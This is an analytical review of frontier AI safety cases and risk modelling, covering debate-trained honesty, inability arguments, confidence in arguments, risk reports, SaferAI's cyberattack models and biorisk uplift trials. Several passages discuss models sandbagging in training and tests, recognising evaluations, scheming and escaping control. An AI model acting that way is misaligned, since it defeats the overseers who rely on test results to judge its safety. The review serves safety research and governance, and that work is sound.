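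The proposed solution is to train the model through debate. Two AI systems argue over a question, a human judges the debate, and the winner gets the reward. In this version of debate, one system breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The human has to settle only a small part of the argument. If honest answers always earn more reward than dishonest ones, training should make the model honest.

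Buhl and colleagues' argument that a model is safe depends on four claims. The debaters must have learned to play close to their best, and debaters who play that well must be honest in all but a small fraction of cases. That fraction must stay small during use, which is why the developer keeps training the model. Finally, a few dishonest answers must not cause a disaster.

The last claim restricts where the developer can use the model. In the sketch, one copy answers questions but can't run programs. Another works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and is then reset. If one answer in 1,000 is dishonest, 10,000 answers will include about ten false results. A research team could probably tolerate those errors, but a hospital could not let the same model set drug doses unchecked.

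The claim about good play is also hard to support, because a model might deliberately avoid a winning strategy so that training does not reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for ruling this out but do not know how to do it. The experimental evidence for debate is mixed. Debate has helped judges reach correct answers when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but so far not when debaters and judges had much the same information. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong argument this way. Their sketch was the first detailed one for trustworthiness, and the first to rely mainly on a theory of training instead of test results.

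### What the designs were for

Staff of the UK AI Security Institute helped write all four of the later designs. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Institute made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, and its researchers built on the categories in Clymer's original report. These researchers use "sketch" to mean an argument that a developer could make if certain research succeeded. A sketch lets specialists see which missing evidence matters most. The debate paper, for instance, narrows a general worry about deceptive models to the question of whether a model has held back during training.

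In their October 2024 paper, Buhl and colleagues wrote that companies could use finished safety cases to regulate themselves and governments could use them to regulate companies. As in offshore regulation, governments would not have to prescribe particular tests. Buhl and colleagues thought developers could already write rudimentary cases but would need research breakthroughs for more capable systems. Their example was an inability argument with a series of red lines that the model must not cross, and they did not claim that it would be good enough even for near-future models.

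The debate paper notes that by 2025 Google DeepMind had committed to safety cases for future systems that cross its thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to similar documents. Safety engineers such as Feakins and colleagues object that the designs mostly justify a finished model, whereas other industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

### Which inability arguments no longer work

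In 2024 developers relied on inability arguments, stated or implied, for almost every severe risk. The 2025 paper on misuse cites OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of a high-risk threshold, and Anthropic's that there was a substantial probability its next model would need stricter safeguards. Anthropic activated those safeguards in May 2025. Because the burden of proof is on the developer, it can't use an inability argument once it can't rule out the ability, even if nobody has demonstrated it.

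The inability argument about cyberattacks no longer works for OpenAI's most capable models. A model that can find and exploit unreported software flaws, as Astra did, can presumably raise a data analyst to the level of an apprentice, so the hospital case above would fail at the step that relies on test results. OpenAI's limits on who can use these abilities don't change this, because an inability argument has to hold without safeguards.

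It is also harder to argue that a model is too weak to cause harm by itself. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues described autonomous attacks by AI systems as speculative. The break-in at Hugging Face less than two years later shows that models like OpenAI's agents could do damage if they were scheming, although it does not show that those agents were scheming.

Anthropic's commitment to keep its filters for non-novel weapons suggests that it no longer relies on its best models being unable to help with them. But an inability argument may still be possible for novel weapons, which have a higher threshold.

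Whether a model is unable to automate AI research has become a matter of judgment, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.6. It is easier to argue that a model falls short of the threshold Anthropic adopted later the same month, but mainly because that threshold is higher.

Evaluation awareness weakens the remaining inability arguments. Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in tests. A model that recognises a test will not necessarily underperform in it, but developers can no longer assume that it is unable to.

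Inability arguments still suit small models and those well behind the most capable ones. A hospital that buys a small model to summarise discharge letters may need only a few tests to show that the model can't help anyone break into a network.

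## How much confidence a safety case deserves: the debate of 2024 to 2026

Suppose a safety case depends on ten claims all being true, and confidence in each claim is 95%. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If nobody knows how the claims are related, the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It falls to 50% if no two claims are ever false together, because their 5% chances of being false then add up. If a single cause would make all ten false, the chance that they are all true is still 95%.

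An argument can therefore look solid at every step but still deserve little confidence overall. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about how developers should deal with this, and some doubt that safety cases for the most capable models are worth the effort.

### Putting a number on an argument

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried the calculation on part of the template for cyberattacks by Goemans and colleagues. The template relies on the developer to notice any new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. This depends on three claims, to which Barrett and colleagues gave probabilities purely for illustration:

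- monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day (60%)
- staff revise the safety case within five days of the detection (90%)
- the model goes offline within one day of the main safety claim becoming false (80%)

Multiplied together, these come to 43%. The argument also needs four further claims to justify its steps, and with those included the figure fell to about 20%. When Barrett and colleagues added up the doubts instead, the total exceeded 100%, so the guaranteed confidence was zero. To reach 95% for this small part of the case, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven claims, whichever method it used. (Barrett and colleagues state that the minimum from adding up doubts assumes independent claims. In fact it holds however the claims are related.)

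Confidence in an argument is different from the risk the argument describes. Suppose a developer is 95% confident in an argument that its model has a 1 in a million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If the argument is wrong, the chance might be 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 2,000 (5% × 1%), roughly 500 times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Barrett and colleagues note that a developer can make a weaker claim about the risk to have more confidence in it.

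Their procedure comes from Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby in which engineers check the logic before they calculate anything. While a defeater remains unresolved, the claim it attacks counts as "unsupported", and so does every claim above it. This stops a developer from using an average to hide a fatal objection. For example, if there is evidence that the company ignored its own emergency procedure last year, the 80% for taking the model offline cannot be used until somebody has dealt with that evidence or explicitly accepted the remaining doubt.

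Barrett and colleagues want three groups to look for defeaters. The people who wrote the safety case start by imagining that it has failed and asking what the most likely reason is. Their coworkers from outside the project look next, followed by outsiders such as evaluation organisations, as METR has since done for some developers. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, in which the biases of the defence and the prosecution partly cancel out. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved credited this partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. A team with limited time should start with the defeaters that are most likely to succeed, would do the most damage to the argument and take the least work to investigate.

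To assign probabilities to the individual claims, Barrett and colleagues suggest a Delphi exercise in which language models replace the experts, because anyone can rerun it and read the reasoning. But a reproducible result can still be wrong, since models trained on similar text may share the same mistaken ideas about how attackers work. A developer also should not rely on its own model to judge the case for releasing that model.

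### Objections to the numbers

Both calculations give lower confidence to a more detailed argument. If one claim held with 95% confidence is replaced by five smaller claims at 98% each, the product falls to about 90%, even though a reader can check the reasoning more easily. Bloomfield and Rushby let engineers adjust the result by hand to compensate. Barrett and colleagues call such adjustments ad hoc and subjective, and would at least require a written justification.

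The calculations also assume that every claim is necessary, which leaves out the most obvious way to gain confidence. Two separate lines of evidence for the same claim, each with a 20% chance of being misleading, will both mislead only 4% of the time if they fail independently. Independence is hard to achieve inside one company. In the cyberattack example, the same budget and staff might support monitoring, revision and shutdown, so a shortage of people could slow all three.

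A more basic difficulty is that experts would have to estimate probabilities for attacks nobody can describe yet. To assess the doubt about monitoring, they would have to estimate how often it would miss a new kind of attack and how much damage the attack would do. But the template included monitoring because nobody knows what those attacks will look like. Barrett and colleagues do not solve this problem, and suggest that developers may have to rely more on resilience, the ability of other systems to withstand an attack that gets through.

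Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend this kind of calculation mainly for less critical systems and advise caution about the absolute values. The British AI Security Institute lists how to quantify confidence among its open problems. The numbers are more useful for comparing parts of a case than for judging the whole. In the example, raising confidence in detection from 60% to 90% would lift the product of the three claims from 43% to 65%, while raising confidence in the revision process from 90% to 99% would lift it only to 48%. The developer should therefore spend its money on detection. This conclusion holds even if the estimates are fairly far off, but a claim that the whole case is 95% certain would not.

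### Safety cases that change after release

A safety case may deserve less confidence a month after release than it did at release. A "dynamic safety case" is one that engineers keep connected to measurements of the working system and revise when those measurements change. Habli and colleagues describe a safety case for AI as "living" in this sense. The table applies the idea to the three claims about new attacks and to the earlier example of an untrained person attacking a hospital. The triggers in the table are invented.

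| Claim | What the developer keeps measuring | What would trigger a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day | Time from an attack's first known use to the developer's first alert | News of an attack that began three days ago |
| Staff revise the case within five days | Time taken in real revisions and in drills | A drill that takes eight days |
| The model goes offline within one day | Time taken in shutdown drills | A customer's copy that keeps running after the order |
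| Untrained users cannot break into a hospital network with the model's help | Scores on hacking exercises, repeated as prompts and tools improve | A score above the agreed limit |

Some claims have no such gauge. The hospital argument also assumes that the exercises predict success against real networks, and the developer may learn that this is false only from a real attack. If a monitor reports nothing, there may have been no attacks, or it may have missed them. Even if everyone meets the three deadlines, the model stays available for up to a week after the first attack, and the criminals may have locked the hospital's records by then. A dynamic case limits how long a developer relies on a false claim, but it doesn't make the original claim more likely to be true.

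### The objection from safety engineers

Starting a safety case too late can also reduce the confidence it deserves. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model, when work on the case should begin while the developer can still change the model. They single out the method of Clymer and colleagues, which applies to a "deployment window" and treats training decisions as a possible extension.

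For example, a developer could remove some information about biological weapons from the training data, or reject a design that performs better but makes the model's written reasoning harder to follow. Tests at release might not distinguish a model that never learned how to make a pathogen from one that learned but refuses to explain. If somebody later finds a trick that defeats the refusals, only the second model could help them. A reviewer who knows how the developer trained each model therefore has a reason to trust the first more. Feakins and colleagues also recommend a hazard log, a running record that a company can use to track hazards and who has to do what about each one.

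Feakins and colleagues also question the reasons given for using safety cases at all. Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues both appeal to the method's use in other industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this experience no longer supports the use of safety cases for AI if researchers leave out the techniques those industries rely on. The criticism is fair, although the evidence that safety cases work in those industries is itself weak.

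The criticisms of the notation are less serious. Barrett and colleagues had already expanded part of the cyberattack template to include an explicit justification for each step, so the argument that Feakins and colleagues found missing there is easy to supply. Feakins and colleagues also reject a proposal by Clymer and colleagues to turn successful arguments into hard standards. A fixed template could bring back the rigid rules that safety cases were meant to replace.

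### Their own example

Feakins and colleagues use Goal Structuring Notation to sketch the kind of safety case they want instead. The top goal is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They place two hazardous events below it: the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it is deceptively aligned, meaning it appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each stage.

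The paper works through the weapons risk in more detail. The training data is too large for the developer to remove all the dangerous information in it, so the developer uses people's ratings of the model's answers to train it to refuse dangerous requests. This training is imperfect, so the developer adds "deliberative alignment", which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Some risk remains, and training on the ratings may also make the model more sycophantic, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The risk owner has to decide whether to accept these side effects or pay for more safeguards.

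On deception, Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, reported that deliberative alignment could cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A full safety case would have to explain what those percentages measure and whether the models' awareness of being evaluated affected them.

The example connects safeguards to stages of development more clearly than the earlier designs do. But its evidence comes from published research rather than tests of a particular model, and it sets no acceptable level for the remaining risk. Its top goal covers only catastrophes, although Feakins and colleagues criticise others for defining harm so narrowly. They call the example a basic argument to build on, and it supports their view of how to organise a safety case better than the view that one can be completed.

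### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues at York had proposed a larger structure a year earlier, called BIG for "balanced, integrated and grounded". A balanced argument weighs safety against other values, such as fairness and privacy. An integrated argument connects technical claims to the people and organisations that use the system. A grounded argument starts from established safety practice, such as hazard analysis.

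The top level is an ethical argument, which must show, among other things, that no group bears all the risk and gets none of the benefit. The next level contains arguments about each complete system, including its human operators. The lowest level contains arguments about the AI models, with separate modules for single-purpose and general-purpose models.

One of the worked examples is a satellite that detects wildfires. Engineers derive numerical requirements from the hazards and give a reason for each one, which a firefighter could dispute. The main hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, so the system must, for example, identify 95% of the active fires in its images, locate each one to within 200 metres and alert the services within three hours of its start. A second hazard is that crews go to a fire that does not exist, so the system must not raise more false alarms than the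 existing service, which averages 52 a month.

The rest of the system can also make up for a weak model. If an AI component steers a drone, a simple monitor can block any sudden change of direction, so the engineers need less confidence in the component itself. Similarly, a hospital that uses a general-purpose model to suggest drug doses could have conventional software reject any dose above a fixed limit.

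This works less well when a developer offers a model to the public, because a criminal who uses it to plan an attack will not install a monitor. Habli and colleagues reply that even then the model does not cause harm on its own. The criminal also needs a motive and resources, so the argument should cover the society around the model. That is true, but the developer controls very little of that society. For the general-purpose model itself, the BIG argument shows where the missing argument belongs but does not supply it. It mostly points to capability tests, audits, red teams and the early templates that Feakins and colleagues criticise.

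### Could developers finish in time?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, doubts that better structure would be enough. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025), he considers AI that could replace virtually everyone who does intellectual work, and asks whether a company could show that such an AI has less than a 0.25% chance, over its lifetime, of causing an existential catastrophe such as human extinction. If a company builds such an AI within four years, he puts the chance that it could show this below 20%.

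One obstacle is theft, since the company would have to protect the model against the most determined operations of the most capable states. Greenblatt thinks no AI company is likely to manage this in four years. Another obstacle is that the model might be scheming. Even if the evidence turned out to be very favourable, which he considers about 15% likely, he might still put the chance of scheming at 3%. The company would then need a further argument that cuts the risk by a factor of about 12, to 0.25%. He thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that restrictions on the model could not provide even a tenfold reduction without unacceptable drawbacks.

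Earlier AI systems might help with the research. On optimistic assumptions, Greenblatt estimates that they would add the equivalent of six years' work. But five of those years would come from systems that make research ten times faster, and the company would first need to show that these systems were not sabotaging the research.

Greenblatt does not expect companies to wait for a good safety case, because a pause might last many years and ruin their ability to compete. He thinks the more responsible companies probably shouldn't pause alone, since they could use their models to reduce the danger from others. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 fits his expectation that companies will delay only briefly, but it involved a much less capable model and is weak evidence of what a company would do if it believed the risk was extreme. Greenblatt expects that at least some would stop if they thought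 the chance of catastrophe was above 50%.

His percentages are one person's judgments, and his conclusion depends on the risk limit he chose. He accepts that a case for a 5% risk would be more feasible, but thinks it would still require the same level of security. His forecast is also about companies and their deadlines, and replacing the safety case with another kind of document would not make a model harder to steal or its goals easier to verify.

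### Safety cases or risk reports?

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Greenblatt makes a different objection, that writing a safety case has "bad epistemic effects". Researchers who set out to show that a model is safe will look less hard for evidence that it is dangerous, especially if the company intends to release the model anyway. This is close to Leveson's older warning about confirmation bias.

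He would prefer companies to publish risk reports setting out the strongest evidence on both sides. A report would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff and any risks the company could not rule out, but would not have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk. Outside experts without a financial interest would check the company's redactions and comment on whether the remaining text was misleading. Anthropic has since adopted the name "risk report", and its first one ran to 104 pages. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticizes the report for leaving out some risks without explanation and proposes a section called "Risks Not Considered".

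Greenblatt acknowledges a serious argument against his proposal. If evidence is scarce and companies can avoid looking for it, a company may report no compelling evidence of danger, which could be taken as permission to continue. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the same lack of evidence would count against release. He agrees with the principle, but expects that, in practice, developers would write bad safety cases and nobody would stop them. As a compromise, he proposes including a safety case in the risk report, together with criticism of it.

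A reader commenting on the Redwood Research post doubts that a document's title would make its writers more willing to discuss extreme dangers. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt is describing how AI researchers misuse the method. Their reply is only partly convincing. People in an industry with long experience of the method wrote the Nimrod's safety case, and they still assumed that the aircraft was safe. The task of arguing for safety creates the temptation to assume it. Better training in the notation won't remove that temptation, but a developer can reduce it by paying people to argue the opposite.

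Staff of the AI Security Institute defend safety cases on more modest grounds. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* that safety cases can help to demonstrate safety to decision-makers and support companies' existing commitments. In the accompanying introduction, Buhl and colleagues describe engineers who consult an unfinished case while deciding whether to train a model to refuse requests for help with bank theft. This example partly answers the complaint that safety cases come too late. Feakins and colleagues still find the treatment of development too brief. They also object that Hilton and colleagues seem to reserve arguments about a company's culture for less capable systems, although a careful organisation arguably matters more when a model is dangerous.

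An unfinished case can also be useful for research. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) explains how the Institute's alignment team breaks a broad safety claim into smaller problems that different people can study at the same time. If one proves unsolvable, the researchers learn where the argument fails. This use requires neither a finished case nor a company willing to pause, so Greenblatt's forecast does not undermine it.

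How much confidence a safety case deserves matters much more when the case decides whether a company may release a model. A developer that cannot finish the argument has learned something important, and the method has worked up to that point. Whether the developer then stops depends on who has the authority to stop it. A commenter on Greenblatt's post about risk reports suggested that the comparison with safety cases would look quite different if somebody evaluated them and could restrict a company's research when safety was in doubt. Britain's offshore oil and gas operators already work under a rule of this kind.

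## Estimating a risk: scenarios, probabilities and expert judgement, 2024 to 2026

A regulator with the power to block a release would still need to know how large the risk is. Capability tests don't measure this, because they leave out how many people would misuse a model, how often they would try and how much damage they would do. In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, published several papers on how to estimate the risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that most existing work either built scenarios or tried to estimate risk, but did not combine the two. For instance, a developer might measure a model's hacking ability without describing any attack that somebody could carry out with it.

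### A worked example

Suppose 200 criminal groups attack hospitals with ransomware (all figures in this example are invented). The probability for each step applies only to groups that have completed the previous steps.

| Input | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 200 | 200 |
| Attacks per group per year | 2 | 3 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 10% | 12% |
| Chance of reaching the patient records, once inside | 20% | 25% |
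| Chance of encrypting them, once there | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 1% | 1.5% |
| Successful attacks per year | 4 | 9 |
| Damage at $5 million each | $20 million | $45 million |

The AI model therefore adds $25 million in damage a year. If it increased only the number of attacks, or only their success rate, the damage would be $30 million, an increase of $10 million. Both increases together add $25 million rather than $20 million because the extra attacks are also more likely to succeed.

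The probabilities of the three steps are multiplied because a group has to complete all of them. When there are several ways to complete a step, a group that tries them all fails only if every one fails. For example, the 10% chance of getting in without AI might come from a 4% chance of tricking an employee and a 6.25% chance of finding an unpatched machine. If a group tries both and the two are independent, both fail 90% of the time (0.96 × 0.9375), so the group gets in 10% of the time.

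### Which input matters most

In a model that multiplies its inputs, an error of 10% in any one of them changes the result by 10%, so the least certain input matters most. Here that is probably the success rate with AI. The next table shows the yearly damage for three success rates and three numbers of attacks.

| Success rate with AI | 2 attacks per group | 3 attacks per group | 4 attacks per group |
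|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 million | $30 million | $40 million |
| 1.5% | $30 million | $45 million | $60 million |
| 4% | $80 million | $120 million | $160 million |

With three attacks per group, the damage ranges from $30 million to $120 million depending on the success rate. With a success rate of 1.5%, it ranges only from $30 million to $60 million depending on the number of attacks. A developer with money for one more study should therefore use it to study the success rate.

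If all nine results are equally likely, the average is $65 million, above the best guess of $45 million, because the high results are further from the best guess than the low ones. The chance of more than $100 million in damage is two in nine, or about 22%. A Monte Carlo simulation does the same on a larger scale. A computer picks a random value for each input from the range experts consider plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of results.

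The nine results are equally likely only if the number of attacks and the success rate are independent. Criminals would probably attack more often if attacks worked more often. If the two always rose together, only the results on the diagonal would be possible ($20 million, $45 million and $160 million). The average would then be $75 million, and the chance of exceeding $100 million would be one in three. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out SaferAI's method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and acknowledge that they do not yet measure this kind of dependence between the success rate and the number of attackers.

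### Where the numbers come from

Murray and colleagues begin by choosing scenarios. Standard lists of attackers, targets and types of attack give 560 combinations, far too many to model. They drop unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military systems, and favour those that have been common or that AI is likely to make easier.

They then split each scenario into steps that an expert can estimate. Smaller steps are easier to match with a test of a model's abilities, but splitting can also introduce errors. An expert who estimates how often a state's hackers get into a network can draw on everything he knows about past break-ins. If he has to estimate each method separately, the total will omit any method that isn't on the list.

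Modellers can estimate probabilities for the world without AI from incident reports and crime statistics, then have a security expert review them. The team tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This is some evidence that he was not simply approving what he was sent, though the test involved only one person.

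Risk is harder to estimate for the world with AI because nobody has statistics on how often attackers succeed with a particular model. Murray and colleagues use benchmark scores as indirect evidence. They show experts the hardest task that a hypothetical model can reliably solve and ask how likely an attacker using that model would be to complete a given step of an attack.

SaferAI first tried this on a single step, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). In that step, a criminal group has already sent a convincing phishing email to a large company and now has to develop and deploy malware. The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. Forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The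 experts thought the models of the time would raise it to between 30% and 35%, and a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

The second range is wide mainly because the experts worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions from the same material. One exercise had taken the fastest human team about four hours. For a model that could solve it, the three experts in one group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, while the two in the other both gave 33%. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills and would gain a lot from such a model. The second group thought that real malware development involves many connected problems that an isolated exercise leaves out.

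Murray and colleagues point out that more exercises of the same kind would not settle this disagreement, and they recommend trials that compare people with and without AI on something closer to the real task. The pilot was also very small, with only seven experts answering every question, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood it. Some participants said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had raised their estimates.

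### Nine models of cyberattack

SaferAI and its collaborators next built nine complete risk models, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, invited 43 security experts to estimate how AI affects one of these risks, ransomware attacks on small companies, and nine accepted. This model required about 50 sets of estimates from each expert, and the process can take weeks or months. For the other eight models, the researchers used a language model to simulate five security experts.

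They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware model to compare them with the humans. The two groups' probability estimates were similar, differing by 6% on average. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. When three quantities that are each 70% lower are multiplied together, the product is about 37 times smaller (1 ÷ 0.3³). For the whole model, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

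According to the models, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was in phishing by amateurs, where AI could help research victims and write personalised emails. The inputs behind these increases varied by scenario, with AI sometimes leading to more attacks and sometimes making each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

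The risk fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the estimates for the world without AI, which lowers the average by removing the worst outcomes. In the hospital example, deleting the 4% row would cut the average from $65 million to $37.5 million without changing the best guess. The two decreases are therefore poor evidence that AI reduces either risk.

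The models assume that attackers can get past a developer's safeguards and that defenders don't improve their methods in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates, while leaving out entirely new kinds of attack lowers them. The models also measure harm only in dollars, so in a hospital scenario they would omit harm to patients from late treatment unless somebody put a price on the delay. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, though they think the models can help compare risks and decide where defences are most urgent.

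The figures also go out of date quickly. The strongest model the researchers considered solved 55% of the Cybench exercises, and less than a year later OpenAI's Astra was finding unreported software flaws. The estimates for an AI system that can solve every exercise are therefore probably more relevant now than those for 2025 systems.

### From laboratory skill to an epidemic

There are few past biological attacks to learn from. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people would be in 2028. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Even if such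 an epidemic killed only 100,000 people, expected deaths would rise from 300 to 1,500 a year. These estimates link a test result directly to the risk of an epidemic, so they don't show which steps the experts thought AI would make easier.

A laboratory trial can provide evidence about one step in a risk scenario. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone. Both groups had little laboratory experience, with average scores of 4.3 and 4.6 out of 30. They attempted tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic code. Four people with language models (about 5%) completed the whole sequence, compared with five without them (about 7%). For a typical single task, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied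 the chance of success by 1.4, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

A modeller could use 1.4 as the multiplier for the laboratory step but should also run the model with both ends of the range. If novices without AI had a 1% chance of completing the step, their chance with AI would be between 0.74% and 2.62%. The trial makes a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices' laboratory work unlikely, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

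The trial is weaker evidence about later models, and there seems to be no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. A newer model might give better advice when an experiment fails, and users might have become better at asking for it. The trial also did not test whether AI helps trained biologists, or whether it helps anyone obtain materials or release a pathogen.

Tests on a computer show a larger uplift than the physical trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A modeller who used this result would multiply by about 3.4 instead of 1.4, which would more than double the estimated risk. For the laboratory step, the physical trial is the better input, because a person can understand a written procedure and still contaminate the cells. The computer tests may be a better guide to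 planning and design, although novices with and without AI did about equally well on long-form questions about viruses.

The Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions about the laboratory trial at the request of Active Site, the organisation behind it. According to the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, people with strong forecasting records predicted the results better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028.

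They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of an outbreak would only double. This is reasonable if novices who lack laboratory skills account for only part of the risk. If their share were a quarter, for example, multiplying it by five would double the total (0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2). A modeller who applied the fivefold uplift to the whole risk would then overestimate the total by a factor of 2.5.

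### Turning an estimate into a limit

The American civil aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Murray and colleagues hope that regulators or developers will eventually set similar numerical limits for AI. The capability thresholds in developers' frameworks trigger safeguards, but they don't limit the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

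A limit on a whole category of harm has to be divided among the scenarios in the model. Suppose a government will accept at most $100 million a year in extra damage from all ransomware attacks that use AI, and attacks on hospitals account for a fifth of that damage. The limit for the hospital scenario is then $20 million. The extra damage in the earlier example was $25 million, so the developer would have to improve its safeguards. Total damage in the hospital scenario could be at most $40 million a year, or eight successful attacks. With 600 attempts a year, the safeguards would have to keep the attackers' success rate to about 1.3% or less. Engineers can then compare this target with evidence on how well the safeguards work.

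A limit on average damage can still allow a small chance of a disaster. A regulator could instead require, for example, that the chance of more than $100 million in damage stay below 5%. In the nine results above, that chance is 22%, well over the limit. But SaferAI's method estimates the upper end of the range least well. The experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about the average, and Murray and colleagues say this probably underestimates the total risk when rare events cause most of the damage. They recommend modelling such events separately.

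Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They leave the level of acceptable risk to democratic debate, since no calculation can determine how much danger a society should accept in return for a useful technology.

### The objection of false precision

The example's estimate of $45 million depends on several guesses. Touzet and colleagues themselves warn that people give numbers too much weight, especially exact-looking ones. The evidence in this field supports the warning. Two small groups of experts drew very different conclusions from the same hacking exercises, and the estimates of human and simulated experts sometimes differed by a factor of more than ten. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that studies of AI and biological risk were often speculative or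 limited in their methods. Running a simulation 10,000 times can't correct such inputs and may make them look more reliable than they are.

Supporters of numerical estimates reply that a company that releases a model has already acted on some estimate of the risk, even if nobody wrote it down. Outsiders cannot check an unstated estimate, and a claim that a model does not "significantly" increase risk is compatible with almost any outcome. But if a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and the reported damage doesn't change, they can tell that something in the model needs correcting.

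SaferAI has made at least one prediction of this kind, based on BountyBench, a benchmark built from real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to report. One of SaferAI's risk models predicts that once AI can solve all the benchmark's tasks, each ransomware group will carry out many more attacks, enough for security companies to notice. This would still be an imperfect test, because defences, policing and AI models all change at the same time, so an increase in attacks could have several causes.

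Broad bands are a possible compromise. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, adapts a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. Assessors place each harm in one of six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and in a band of likelihood. To estimate the likelihood, they multiply three probabilities:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

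With invented values of 80%, 10% and 1%, the result is 0.08%, or 8 in 10,000. A band might run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A second assessor who put the last probability at 0.5% would get 4 in 10,000 and choose the same band, so the two would not waste time arguing over a difference that neither could defend. But a safeguard that halved the risk would also leave it in the same band, and the developer would get no credit for it.

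The reply to the objection is a convincing reason to publish estimates, provided that the ranges and reasoning are published with them, but a much weaker reason to let a single figure decide whether a company may release a model. If some plausible inputs put the estimated damage above the limit and others put it below, nobody yet knows whether the model meets the limit.

### Why loss of control is harder to model

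The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to model loss of control as well as misuse. Modellers of misuse can start from past crimes and estimate how AI changes them. This method does not work for loss of control, because the risk without AI is zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift still gives zero. Modellers would have to estimate directly how often a system might try to escape human control and how often it would succeed, without police or insurance records of either.

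The evidence from tests is also less trustworthy, because a model with goals of its own might underperform deliberately, whereas a criminal in the hospital scenario has no influence on the benchmark scores that modellers use to estimate his chances. Deliberate underperformance would make every estimate based on the model's scores too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect that if modellers included the possibility of misleadingly low scores, it would outweigh every other source of uncertainty.

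Loss of control may also occur without a sequence of separate failures. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which engineers use to study how a complex system can become unsafe even when its parts work. Engineers draw the system as a set of controllers that give instructions and receive feedback, then ask what would happen if each instruction were missing, wrong, too early or too late.

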